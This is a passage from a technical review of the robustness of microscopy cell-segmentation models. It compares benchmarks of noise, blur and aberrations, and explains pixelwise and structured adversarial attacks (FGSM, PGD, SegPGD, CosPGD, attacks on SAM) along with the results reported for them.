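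A model can also look robust because it responds weakly to everything, including real changes in the cell. One can check for this by changing the objects and measuring how much the masks change. Chai and colleagues shrank the mitochondria by one pixel (about 65 nanometres) or enlarged them by one to three pixels. On average, the U-Net's outlines moved 88% as far as the true ones, the FCN's 77% and the active-mask algorithm's 53%. The FCN, whose scores declined least under noise, was less sensitive to real changes than the U-Net.

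The ranking was less clear on 16 real images, which had no reference masks. The U-Net drew mitochondria too large and merged neighbouring ones, and Chai and colleagues judged the active-mask results better in this respect. The real images had an average ratio of 7.4, so heavy noise is an unlikely cause. The networks had trained only on artificial images, which did not fully reproduce the brightness patterns of real mitochondria, especially at their edges.

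### A benchmark of ten models

Yang also co-authored a larger benchmark, *Benchmarking robustness of deep neural networks in semantic segmentation of fluorescence microscopy* (Zhong, Li and Yang, 2024), which uses a neural network to generate the textures. It tested ten models, including DeepLab, a convolutional network developed for photographs, and the Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

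*Robustness Benchmark Datasets for Semantic Segmentation of Fluorescence Images Updated* (Zhong, Li and Yang, 2024) describes three datasets, ER-C, Mito-C and Nucleus-C, which show the endoplasmic reticulum (a network of thin membranes inside the cell), mitochondria and nuclei. The researchers trained a generative adversarial network to turn hand-annotated masks into realistic microscope images. In this kind of network, one part generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The masks serve as exact references for the generated images.

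The generator also learns to reproduce the noise in the real images, so a second step removes it. Otherwise, the researchers would be adding noise to images that already contained an unknown amount, and they could not set the signal-to-noise ratio precisely. Finally, they degraded the denoised images using six signal-to-noise ratios (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8), five levels of uniform blur, five levels of blur that varies across the image, and adversarial attacks.

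The first release of the data, in 2022, contained only Gaussian noise. The 2024 update replaced it with a mixture of Poisson and Gaussian noise. The change matters for segmentation because Poisson noise, unlike Gaussian noise, is stronger in brighter areas and so gives a clue to where the bright objects are.

Zhong and colleagues found that models that are robust on photographs may perform poorly on fluorescence images. Plausible reasons are that fluorescence images are mostly dark, often have a single channel instead of three colours, and can contain structures only a few pixels wide. A model that tolerates noise in photographs by relying on the overall shape of large objects has little to rely on when segmenting a thin membrane.

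Rankings of general-purpose models depend on the type of corruption. In *Empirical Evaluation of Invariances in Deep Vision Models* (2025), which tested models outside microscopy, the strongest blur reduced Mask2Former's mean IoU only from 0.73 to 0.68, but PSPNet's from 0.69 to 0.25. Gaussian noise, however, reduced Mask2Former's to 0.35. A biologist who chose Mask2Former for its tolerance of blur would also have to test it with noise, and the result of Zhong and colleagues suggests testing it on fluorescence images as well.

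The benchmark also showed new connections between the models' robustness to corruptions and to adversarial attacks. Both kinds of test started from the same clean images, so differences in the cells can't explain the connections. Plausibly, outlines are vulnerable to both where the margin between classes changes gradually across the image. But a model's resistance to corruptions only partly predicts its resistance to attacks, because the effects of random noise mostly cancel out, unlike those of an attack.

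Zhong and colleagues checked their findings by running the models on real microscope images of several modalities, without adding any degradation. The results agreed with those on the synthetic images. This agreement makes it less likely that the findings come from quirks of the image generator, which was a concern because Chai and colleagues' networks behaved so differently on real images. It does not confirm the effect of any particular noise level, because nobody controlled the noise in the real images. The benchmark also tests semantic segmentation, so it doesn't measure how often corruption merges two nuclei into one.

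### Blur and colour in blood smears

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kujur, 2026) tests several corruptions that the benchmark's noise and blur levels leave out. Kujur trained a UNet++, a U-Net with extra connections between its two halves, on 280 images of stained blood smears. The model labels each pixel as background or as the cytoplasm or nucleus of a white blood cell. Kujur then applied seven perturbations, each at five levels of severity, to 80 test images.

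Kujur scored the masks with the ordinary Dice score and with a "boundary Dice" score that compares only outlines. To compute it, one takes the outermost layer of pixels from the predicted region and from the reference region and calculates the Dice score of those two thin rings. A third measure, the 95th-percentile outline error, is the distance within which 95% of outline points lie from the other outline. At the highest severity, the averages were:

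| Perturbation | Strongest setting | Dice | Boundary Dice | 95th-percentile outline error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9594 | 0.3416 | 3.08 |
| Blur | radius 2.25 pixels | 0.9586 | 0.3340 | 3.03 |
| JPEG compression | quality 25 | 0.9585 | 0.3355 | 3.11 |
| Noise | standard deviation 20 grey levels | 0.9566 | 0.3379 | 3.35 |
| Gamma | exponent 0.5 | 0.9426 | 0.2706 | 3.97 |
| Stain shift | red × 1.25, green × 0.875, blue × 1.35 | 0.9422 | 0.2559 | 5.89 |
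| Brightness | × 1.6 | 0.9224 | 0.2781 | 5.73 |
| Contrast | × 1.75 | 0.8815 | 0.2588 | 8.27 |

(The gamma perturbation raises each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power. An exponent of 0.5 lightens the darker tones most.)

Blur, noise and compression lowered the Dice score by less than 0.003. The strongest contrast shift lowered it by 0.078. Most of that loss came in the last two levels, as the score was still 0.9419 at the third.

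The ranking in the table partly reflects how far Kujur pushed each perturbation, so it doesn't show that brightness is inherently more harmful than noise. The mildest brightness setting, a 12% increase, changes a mid-grey pixel by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise at the fourth severity level has a standard deviation of 16 grey levels out of 255, which is also about 0.06. The Dice score was 0.9579 with the brightening and 0.9568 with the noise, so the brightening did slightly less harm.

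Differences in training don't fully explain the pattern either. Kujur's training images included random blur and noise, which may be why those corruptions reduced performance so little. But changes in brightness, contrast and colour reduced it more, even though the training images included random versions of those too. JPEG compression had almost no effect, although it isn't on the list of training variations. The ranges used in training may matter more than whether a corruption was included.

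Strong brightening can also permanently remove information. Multiplying every pixel value by 1.6 turns anything above 0.625 pure white. Blood smears have a pale background, so pale cytoplasm probably disappears into it in some images. Real overexposure may not behave the same way. *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making* (2026) compared real and artificial overexposure in plant photographs, using networks trained only on unaltered images. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.61 on artificially overexposed photographs but at least 0.95 on genuinely over-lit ones. The networks were classifying plant disease, not segmenting cells, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about simulated lighting.

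The two Dice scores diverge because moving a cell's outline slightly barely changes its area. If a cell is a disc 100 pixels wide and the model draws it one pixel too small all round, the Dice score is 0.98, but the boundary Dice is practically zero because the two one-pixel-thick outlines never overlap. This is also why the clean images score 0.96 on Dice and only 0.34 on boundary Dice. The model's outlines were already off by about one pixel on average before Kujur perturbed the images.

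The strongest contrast shift reduced the Dice score by 8% and the boundary Dice by 24%, while the stain shift reduced them by 2% and 25%. Boundary Dice treats an outline that is one pixel off the same as one that is ten pixels off. The stain shift probably displaced outlines slightly along much of their length, while the contrast shift caused larger errors in some places, as its higher outline error suggests. The contrast shift would be much worse for measuring cell area, but the stain shift could matter just as much for studying the fine shape of a nucleus.

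The small effect of blur probably depends on what is being imaged. Kujur assumes one white blood cell per image, so the cell has no neighbouring white blood cell to merge with. A blur of about 2 pixels barely moves the outline of a large, isolated cell. In a crowded field of small nuclei, the same blur would partly fill the gaps between them. Neither of Kujur's scores measures the number of separate cells.

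### Optical aberrations and current cell models

Peng and colleagues simulated aberrations in images of crowded cells from two datasets. DynamicNuclearNet contains fluorescent nuclei with clear edges, while LIVECell contains unstained cells that often touch or overlap. On the nuclei, they compared versions of Mask R-CNN with different backbones, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Swin-S, a transformer backbone, gave the best results under mild aberrations. Under severe ones, VGG19, an older convolutional backbone, was more stable and outperformed Swin-S.

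On LIVECell, Cellpose 2.0 drew accurate outlines up to an aberration amplitude of 0.2 on the researchers' scale. Beyond that, its outlines became unreliable, and under the strongest aberrations segmentation failed. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of cell but, at a given amplitude, little on the type of aberration. When several aberrations were combined, Cellpose worked acceptably on only two of the eight cell types, BV2 and SkBr3, both round. For the other six, its average precision stayed below 30 out of 100 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and below 15 at 0.75.

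Peng and colleagues also measured how similar the degraded images were to the originals. Similarity fell fastest at small amplitudes, where Cellpose still performed well, and levelled off above 0.4, by which point Cellpose's masks had deteriorated badly. Similarity to the original is therefore a poor guide to how much an image's mask will deteriorate.

The researchers recommend using Cellpose 2.0 without correcting the optics when a single aberration has an amplitude of 0.2 or less. That limit may be too high, because they simulated aberrations by blurring recorded images, which also smooths the noise. A real aberration would spread the light without smoothing the noise, so real images would probably be harder to segment than the simulated ones.

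Heavy noise alone can also make Cellpose fail. *Benchmarking of deep learning algorithms for 3D instance segmentation* (2022) added Gaussian noise to three-dimensional confocal images and ran five segmentation methods on them. Cellpose failed at the highest noise variance, 0.08. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.28, several times that of the strongest noise in Kujur's test.

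These results concern older versions of Cellpose. Nguyen and colleagues tested the current generation with simulated optics and noise. They degraded the 68 test images of the original Cellpose dataset and then restored them in two steps. Their method, DeepBlur, estimated the PSF from each image, and a second network used the estimate to undo the blur. They segmented the sharp, degraded and restored images with CellSAM, Cellpose-SAM and three earlier Cellpose models (cyto, cyto2 and cyto3). Restoration raised the threat score of all five models.

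Cellpose-SAM lost accuracy that sharpening the image could recover, even though its developers had included artificial noise and blur in its training. Blur was probably the main cause, since noise was fairly low in the comparison of the five models. A pixel of full brightness received 2,048 photons on average, which gives a photon ratio of 45, and even a pixel at 5% of that brightness had a ratio of 10. The test did not include StarDist or micro-SAM, another adaptation of SAM to microscopy.

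Nguyen and colleagues also recorded real aberrations. They placed a deformable mirror in the microscope's light path and imaged each of 42 fields of view with the mirror flat and then bent into up to 31 shapes, which gave 1,290 aberrated images. The mirror often didn't take exactly the requested shape, so they estimated each PSF by comparing the sharp and aberrated images of the same field. They used the images to test restoration, not segmentation, and some show a calibration slide instead of cells. But the same design would suit a segmentation test, because outlines drawn once on the sharp image would serve as the reference for every aberrated image of that field.

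## Pixelwise adversarial perturbations

Unlike noise or blur, an adversarial perturbation is found by searching for changes to an image that make a particular model fail. In a pixelwise search, every pixel may change independently, within a set limit on the perturbation's size. Researchers have developed these searches almost entirely on photographs, and only a few studies have applied them to microscope images.

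Suppose x is a clean image, y is its correct mask and θ stands for the model's parameters. The search problem is

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. For segmentation it is usually the cross-entropy, averaged over the N pixels of the mask:

L = −(1/N) Σ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class at pixel j. The search uses the loss instead of the IoU because the IoU changes in jumps as pixels flip and has no useful gradient. The price is that the loss has no upper limit, so it can keep rising after the mask has stopped changing.

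### From one gradient step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and its sign at each pixel determines whether that pixel's value increases or decreases by ε. Because the network is only roughly linear, the gradient changes as the pixels change, and some pixels are moved in the wrong direction.

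Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its clean value back to the limit. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. With the common settings ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel can go from its clean value to its limit in three steps. Later steps mostly correct the pixels whose gradient has changed sign.

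To check whether PGD gets stuck in poor solutions, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several handwritten digits and small photographs. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based search would find a much higher loss. Their models were classifiers, however, and the conjecture is harder to apply to segmentation masks, because two perturbations with the same loss can change the predicted labels of very different numbers of pixels.

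### One perturbation for thousands of pixels

A classifier gives each image one label, so a perturbation that raises the loss far enough will change that label. A segmentation mask has thousands of labels, and the same perturbation has to work for all of them. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) points out that neighbouring labels depend on overlapping areas of the image, so a change that pushes one label towards an error may push the next one back towards the correct class.

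Cross-entropy worsens the competition between pixels by giving more weight to those that are already wrong. With two classes, the loss at a pixel rises at a rate of 1 − p as the correct class's logit falls relative to the other's, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. A correctly labeled pixel with p = 0.95 therefore has a weight of 0.05 in the gradient, while a mislabeled pixel with p = 0.03 has a weight of 0.97, about 19 times as much. As a result, much of each plain PGD step goes toward making wrong pixels more wrong, which doesn't change the mask.

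Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, separated the pixels that are still correct from those that are already wrong and gave them different weights:

L = ((1 − λ)/N) Σ_correct Lⱼ + (λ/N) Σ_wrong Lₖ, with λ = (t − 1)/2T

at step t of T. In the first step only the correct pixels count. Halfway through, they have three times the weight of the wrong ones, and by the end the weights are almost equal. Ignoring the wrong pixels throughout works less well, because some of them drift back to the correct label. Even at the halfway point, the wrong pixel in the example above still contributes about six times as much as the correct one, so the schedule reduces the imbalance without removing it.

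*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaced the division into correct and wrong pixels with a continuous weight. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the model's class probabilities and the one-hot label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For two classes, the weight is p/√(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. The weight is 0.999 at p = 0.95, 0.71 at p = 0.5 and 0.03 at p = 0.03, so a pixel gradually loses influence as its prediction gets worse.

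The three methods differ considerably in strength. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each for 100 steps, with a budget of 8/255, on DeepLabV3, a segmentation model for photographs. They measured the model's mean IoU, the IoU averaged over classes. PGD reduced it to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero.

In one example, PGD and SegPGD made the model assign most of the image to a single class, but the region that belonged to that class was still labelled correctly. Similarly, if a perturbation turns an entire two-class mask into "nucleus", every true nucleus pixel is still correct, and the IoU for nuclei equals the fraction of the image that they cover. The IoU falls to zero only if the perturbation makes the model miss every true nucleus pixel.

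### How weak attacks make models look robust

The worst perturbation a search finds may be much less damaging than the worst one within the budget. If the mask stays accurate, the model may be robust, or the search may have been too weak. The model's score under attack is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case score.

The number of steps alone can decide the result. Gu and colleagues attacked several versions of PSPNet, another segmentation model, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. One version had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with different attacks. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, their mean IoU in percent was:

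| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.98 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| With 3-step PGD | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.30 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
| With 3-step SegPGD | 71.01 | 33.52 | 25.23 | 19.22 | 13.04 |
| With 7-step SegPGD | 70.21 | 27.13 | 25.56 | 24.29 | 23.13 |

After 10 attack steps, the model trained with 3-step SegPGD looks the most robust. After 100 steps, it is much less robust than the model trained with 7-step SegPGD, and the model trained with 3-step PGD has almost no robustness. Agnihotri and colleagues report a similar reversal between architectures. Under SegPGD, PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps but less robust after five or more.

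Even 100 steps of one attack may not be enough to measure a model's robustness. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. They tested 22 adversarially trained models on photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Every model trained on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images fell to nearly zero on every score. They also retrained PSPNet on Cityscapes with the published SegPGD method, and its mean IoU dropped from 59.71% to 0.01% under these attacks.

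Testing a model with a single attack can make it look much more robust than it is. Halmosi and colleagues tested a DeepLabV3 model that had a mean IoU of 49.63% on clean street scenes, averaged image by image. An older attack, which ignores pixels the model already misclassifies, reduced this only to 45.29% when run with small steps. Their own attack reduced it to 0.64%, and combining all ten attacks in the study reduced it to 0.02%. No attack was best against every model. Attacks that worked best on ordinary models were often not the best on adversarially trained ones, so using the same attack on every model can also distort a comparison between them.

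Models trained only on adversarial images kept some robustness, but most became much less accurate on clean images. Two models by Croce, Singh and Hein were exceptions. Under attack, the smaller one had a mean IoU of about 33% when Halmosi and colleagues pooled the pixels of each class over all the images, but only 13% when they averaged the scores image by image. Pooling gives large objects more influence, and the attacks had mostly erased the small ones. In the researchers' example, small birds vanished from the mask while a large bird partly survived. If small nuclei disappear as easily, a pooled score will understate the damage to a cell count.

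### Chosen masks, universal patterns and transfer

The attacks described so far are untargeted: any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the searcher chooses a mask y* and moves the image so as to reduce the loss with respect to it:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y*))).

A targeted attack is harder, because every pixel has to take one particular label, but the resulting mask can look entirely normal.

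*Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) introduced such an attack for medical images. They trained one U-Net to outline the optic disc in photographs of the retina and another to outline skin lesions. For each of 1,000 attacks, the target was the mask of another image chosen at random from the same dataset. The basic attack used every pixel at every step and reached an IoU with the target of only 47% on the eye images and 43% on the skin images. Using only the pixels that did not yet match the target raised this to 94% and 89%, with smaller perturbations. A step size that grew as the mask approached the target raised the eye result to 97%. Competition between pixels therefore hinders attacks on medical U-Nets as well as on models of street scenes.

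The largest change these perturbations made to a single pixel was about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than five times the usual limit of 0.03. Their total size was modest, however. Their Euclidean length on the eye images averaged 2.47, about the same as changing every pixel of a 256 × 256 greyscale image by 0.01. Ozbulak and colleagues describe the changes as mostly invisible. Their experiment does not show whether the attack would work as well under a limit of 0.03 per pixel.

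A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many images, including ones not used to find it. Metzen and colleagues computed one by averaging the gradient over 2,975 training images of street scenes at each step, with one fixed mask from an unrelated scene as the target. With a budget of 10 grey levels out of 255, the pattern gave 91% of the pixels in unseen images the label in the target mask, compared with 61% for a budget of 2 grey levels. Another pattern removed the pedestrian label from 92% of the pedestrian pixels in unseen images and left the labels of 86% of the remaining pixels unchanged.

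The fixed-target pattern also degraded the segmentations of PSPNet, a model that the search had not used. PSPNet's IoU with the correct masks fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its masks did not closely match the target mask either, with an IoU of only 9.5%.

Attacks computed for a single image often transfer poorly from one segmentation model to another. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, suggest that models use context to correct their labels for attacked objects, for instance inferring a motorcycle from its rider, and that different architectures rely on different parts of the image. They improved transfer between models on photographs by computing gradients on copies of the image that kept only randomly placed rectangles. A nucleus on a dark background offers little such context, so attacks might transfer more easily between models that segment nuclei.

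### Tests on stained and fluorescent cells

The most detailed microscopy test uses NuInsSeg, which has 665 images of stained tissue from 31 human and mouse organs, with about 30,700 annotated nuclei. In *Resilience of UNet-Based Models Under Adversarial Conditions in Medical Image Segmentation*, Koishiyeva, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net and an Att-UNet++ to label each pixel as nucleus or background. Att-UNet++ is a UNet++ with attention gates, which control how much fine detail passes between the network's two halves.

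They applied eight perturbations to 66 test images, scaled down to 256 × 256 pixels. All seven attacks had a budget of 0.03, and the six iterated ones took ten steps of 0.005. The eighth perturbation was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean IoU was:

| Perturbation | How it works | UNet | Att-UNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.6845 | 0.6550 |
| FGSM | one gradient-sign step | 0.4899 | 0.4153 |
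| PGD | repeated steps with projection | 0.1893 | 0.1428 |
| MI-FGSM | repeated steps along a running average of past gradients | 0.2441 | 0.1896 |
| NI-FGSM | as MI-FGSM, but with the gradient taken at a point further ahead | 0.1968 | 0.1215 |
| TI-FGSM | combines gradients from shifted copies of the image | 0.2003 | 0.1690 |
| DI-FGSM | transforms the image at random before computing each gradient | 0.1674 | 0.1788 |
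| SI-DI-FGSM | as DI-FGSM, but averages gradients over several modified copies | 0.2246 | 0.1899 |
| Gaussian noise | random changes | 0.2329 | 0.0658 |

Both models did badly under every iterated attack. The validation scores imply that nuclei cover roughly an eighth of each image. If the same is true of the test images, a mask that labelled every pixel as nucleus would have an IoU of about 0.125. PGD reduced Att-UNet++'s IoU to 0.1428, only slightly above that baseline.

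Koishiyeva and colleagues conclude that a more accurate architecture may also be more sensitive to perturbations. They call Att-UNet++ more accurate because it had a Dice score of 0.7160 on the validation images, compared with 0.6424 for the UNet. However, they attacked the models on the test images, where the UNet had the higher Dice score before any perturbation (0.8118, compared with 0.7603). Since Att-UNet++ was already less accurate on these images, its worse results under most perturbations are not evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

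Att-UNet++ lost slightly more in relative terms, keeping 22% of its original IoU under PGD while the UNet kept 28%. This gap is small and comes from two models tested on 66 images. Some of the UNet's scores are also inconsistent with each other. Its Dice score of 0.3284 under noise would normally correspond to an IoU of about 0.20, but the reported IoU is 0.23, and there are similar mismatches for MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM. Small differences within a row of the table therefore mean little.

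The gap between the models is largest in the noise row, but that perturbation was much bigger than the others. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about three-quarters of the random changes exceed 0.03, and their average energy is 11 times the attacks' maximum. The result therefore shows that Att-UNet++ performs poorly under strong noise, but not that noise is as harmful as an attack of the same size. The results of Kujur's blood-smear model, which was trained on images with added noise, barely changed under noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

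The attacks on NuInsSeg were weak by the standard of Halmosi and colleagues. They took ten steps, a number that still gave a misleading ranking of the Cityscapes models, and none gave less weight to pixels that were already misclassified. Most of the variants in the table come from work on making attacks transfer between models, rather than on making them stronger when the attacker has full access to the model. DI-FGSM hurt UNet most and NI-FGSM hurt Att-UNet++ most, so keeping the worst result across attacks for each image would have lowered both models' scores.

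The loss values support this criticism. Under PGD, the UNet had a higher loss than Att-UNet++ (3.73 compared with 2.39), although its masks were better. PGD had apparently raised the loss at pixels that were already misclassified. Koishiyeva and colleagues also plotted how the loss changes around perturbed images, and the surface was smooth for Att-UNet++ and irregular for the UNet. Gradients are a poorer guide on an irregular surface, so the UNet's small advantage may reflect a less successful search, and a stronger attack might remove or reverse it. The finding that neither model is robust would still hold, because a stronger attack could only lower the scores further.

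Two earlier studies attacked U-Nets for cells or nuclei in ways that are less informative about the worst case. *NeuronAlg* (2023) applied FGSM to a U-Net for immunofluorescence images, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.2, and found that a segmentation method that needs no retraining for new datasets did better than neural networks on the perturbed images. But the gradients came from the U-Net, so the perturbations were not optimized against the other method. The larger budgets are also extreme for dark images. A budget of 0.2 is 51 grey levels, more than three times the average brightness of the nucleus images that Jain and colleagues used.

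Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, used a U-Net that segments nuclei to compare their own attack with FGSM, PGD and Square Attack, a black-box method based on random search. They prepared the FGSM and PGD perturbations on an unrelated dataset to imitate an attacker without access to the U-Net. This is a realistic test of one kind of threat, but attacks on segmentation models often transfer poorly, so a U-Net that withstood these perturbations could still fail under a direct attack.

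The fluorescence benchmark of Zhong and colleagues includes adversarial attacks too, but like these studies it scores semantic masks, not separate nuclei.

### What attacks on SAM imply for cell models

A brief search of preprints and PubMed found no pixelwise attack on StarDist, Cellpose or a cell model based on SAM, though a longer search might find one. There is no obvious technical obstacle, since an attack could target the object probabilities and distances that StarDist predicts, and the flow vectors that Cellpose predicts.

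Optical-flow models are a close parallel to Cellpose because they also predict an arrow for each pixel, in their case showing how far it has moved between two frames. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked such a model to shrink every arrow to zero. PGD left parts of the predicted motion almost intact even after 40 steps, while CosPGD, which also works for outputs that are not classes, came much closer to zero across the image. If the same attack shrank all of Cellpose's arrows to zero, every pixel would stay where it started and no cells would form, but a partial success might leave the cells unchanged.

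For models built on SAM, the closest evidence comes from an attack on SAM's encoder. SAM normally needs a prompt, such as a point or a box, to indicate which object to outline. The encoder processes the image without reference to the prompt, and a smaller decoder then combines the two. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, ignored the masks and searched for the perturbation that most changes the encoder's output φ:

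maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

They tested the perturbed images by giving SAM one point inside each of 589 objects in 100 photographs. The average IoU in percent was:

| Perturbation | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for each image | 59.86 | 16.71 | 11.63 | 9.42 | 7.33 |
| Universal | 59.86 | 58.98 | 45.09 | 20.08 | 11.24 |

Changing each pixel by a single grey level (1/255) removed most of SAM's ability to outline objects when the perturbation was tailored to the image. A universal perturbation of the same size, applied unchanged to every image, had almost no effect, and even at 4/255 it did less damage than the tailored one at 1/255.

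This attack is relevant to Cellpose-SAM because it needs neither a prompt nor SAM's decoder. A large change in the encoder's output would probably disturb the arrows that Cellpose-SAM predicts. But Cellpose's developers retrained the encoder, so a perturbation computed for the original SAM might have little effect on Cellpose-SAM. If the perturbation were computed for the retrained encoder instead, its effect might be larger or smaller than on the original.

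Croce and Hein also excluded objects smaller than 900 pixels, which is nearly three times the area of a nucleus 20 pixels wide. In their examples with box prompts, segmentation degraded most for small and medium-sized objects. If this pattern holds for cells, segmentation of nuclei could degrade more than the averages in the table indicate.

A more recent paper, *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, September 2026), reports what looks like an even larger effect on SAM3 and two of its variants, SAM3.1 and EfficientSAM3. These models accept a short phrase as a prompt and outline every matching object. The attack used universal perturbations computed from 1,500 video frames with a budget of 10/255. On images from the same collection, with text prompts, the mean IoU averaged over the three models fell from 78.42% to 3.96%. SAM3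 fell from 87.54% to 0.07%, and EfficientSAM3 from 75.06% to 11.19%. With box prompts on frames from another collection, the average fell less, from 82.24% to 25.41%.

Much of this effect depends on a detector that SAM3 has and the original SAM lacks. The detector estimates the probability that the requested object is present, and the attack pushes that estimate towards 1%. Segmentation with text prompts depends most on the detector, which probably explains why it degraded most. Zhou and colleagues warn that their attack may not work on SAM, SAM2 or conventional segmentation models.

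The drop to 3.96% therefore can't serve as an estimate for Cellpose-SAM or micro-SAM, which build on the original SAM. It does show that newer models trained on large collections of photographs can still fail under one fixed pattern, so starting from a large general-purpose model does not by itself make a cell model robust. A cell model that kept SAM3's detector would be a more direct target, because the same search could try to suppress the estimate that any nuclei are present. Cellpose and StarDist estimate whether a cell is present separately at each pixel, so an attack would have to lower thousands of estimates to empty the mask, but only the few hundred inside a nucleus to delete it.

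## Structured perturbations and the case for studying them

In a pixelwise perturbation of a 256 × 256 image, 65,536 numbers can vary independently. A structured perturbation depends on far fewer numbers, or follows a model of some physical process. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

δ = Bc = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + cₘbₘ.

Each column bₖ of the matrix B is a pattern the size of the image, such as a slow brightness gradient or a wave, and the coefficient cₖ sets how much of it to add. If the patterns are orthonormal, meaning that each has Euclidean length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the energy of δ is c₁² + … + cₘ². A white-box search can use the ordinary pixel gradient g, because the gradient with respect to the coefficients is Bᵀg.

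B limits how much detail a perturbation can have. For example, 33² = 1,089 coefficients describe every combination of waves with up to 16 cycles along each side of a 256 × 256 image. The finest of these waves run diagonally and have a wavelength of about 11 pixels. A sum of waves from this set could darken one side of a nucleus 20 pixels wide, but it could not fill a two-pixel gap between two nuclei without also brightening the nuclei.

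Many realistic changes do more than add a fixed pattern. They have the general form x′ = T(x, c), where T leaves the image unchanged if every coefficient is zero:

| Family | Perturbed image | What the coefficients set |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven lighting | x multiplied pixel by pixel by 1 + Bc | how bright each region is |
| Blur | x convolved with a kernel k(c) | the kernel's width and shape |
| Deformation | x′(p) = x(p + u(p)) at each position p | the displacement field u |
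| Stain change | each pixel's colour multiplied by a 3 × 3 matrix | the entries of the matrix |

For small coefficients, each of these perturbations is close to an additive one whose basis depends on the image. For example, a deformation changes pixels only where the brightness varies, so it alters the edges of nuclei and leaves a uniform background unchanged. The usual limits on perturbation size are poorly suited to deformations, because shifting a bright nucleus sideways by one pixel changes some edge pixels by the nucleus's full brightness, although the picture looks the same. A deformation also changes the correct mask, so the reference outlines have to move with the image.

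### What the restriction costs

A small perturbation δ changes the model's score by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the input image. If δ has length at most r, the most harmful pixelwise perturbation changes the score by about r‖g‖. The most harmful perturbation in a structured family changes it by about r‖Bᵀg‖, where the columns of B form an orthonormal basis for the family. Restricting perturbations to the family therefore keeps a fraction ‖Bᵀg‖/‖g‖ of the worst-case effect for the same r.

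Suppose the family has 1,168 dimensions and the gradient has the same energy in every direction of the 65,536-dimensional space of images. The family then captures 1,168/65,536 of the gradient's energy, or 1.8%. The remaining effect is the square root of that fraction, about 13%. To do the same damage, a perturbation from the family must be about 7.5 times longer, with 56 times the energy.

In the earlier example, where a network labels a pixel as nucleus with probability 0.95, changing every pixel of the image by 0.01 could lower that probability to 0.03. The best perturbation from this family with the same energy would only lower it to 0.89. Relabelling the pixel as background with a perturbation from this family would take a typical change of about 0.034 per pixel, compared with 0.0045 for a pixelwise perturbation. On a scale of 255 grey levels, the change is nearly 9 levels instead of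 about 1, which is large for a fluorescence image with an average brightness of 14.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this square-root rule on four image classifiers, using randomly chosen families. When a family had 1% as many dimensions as the image, the shortest perturbation that changed the label was on average 4% to 10% longer than the rule predicts. For a family of 1,168 dimensions, their theorem also allows the boundary between two classes to curve more than a thousand times as sharply as it can for random noise.

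A perturbation seven times longer than the pixelwise one can still be invisible if the pixelwise one is tiny. Fawzi and colleagues built a family of perturbations from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. The family has 228 times fewer dimensions than the image, so the rule predicts a perturbation about 15 times longer than the pixelwise one. The words they added to a photograph were still too faint to see, but they made the classifier label it a pineapple.

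The families of perturbations that interest microscopists are not random, so how much a perturbation weakens when restricted to one of them depends on which patterns the model responds to. If smooth patterns hold 30% of the gradient's energy, a perturbation restricted to them has 55% of the effect of an unrestricted one of the same size, and must be 1.8 times larger to match it. If they hold 0.1%, it must be 32 times larger. Measuring this share takes one gradient computation per image and no attack, but it describes the model only for small perturbations.

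The disadvantage of structured perturbations also depends on how perturbation size is limited. A limit on the largest pixel change favours pixelwise perturbations, which can change every pixel by the maximum amount. A sine wave that peaks at the same limit has only half the energy of such a perturbation.

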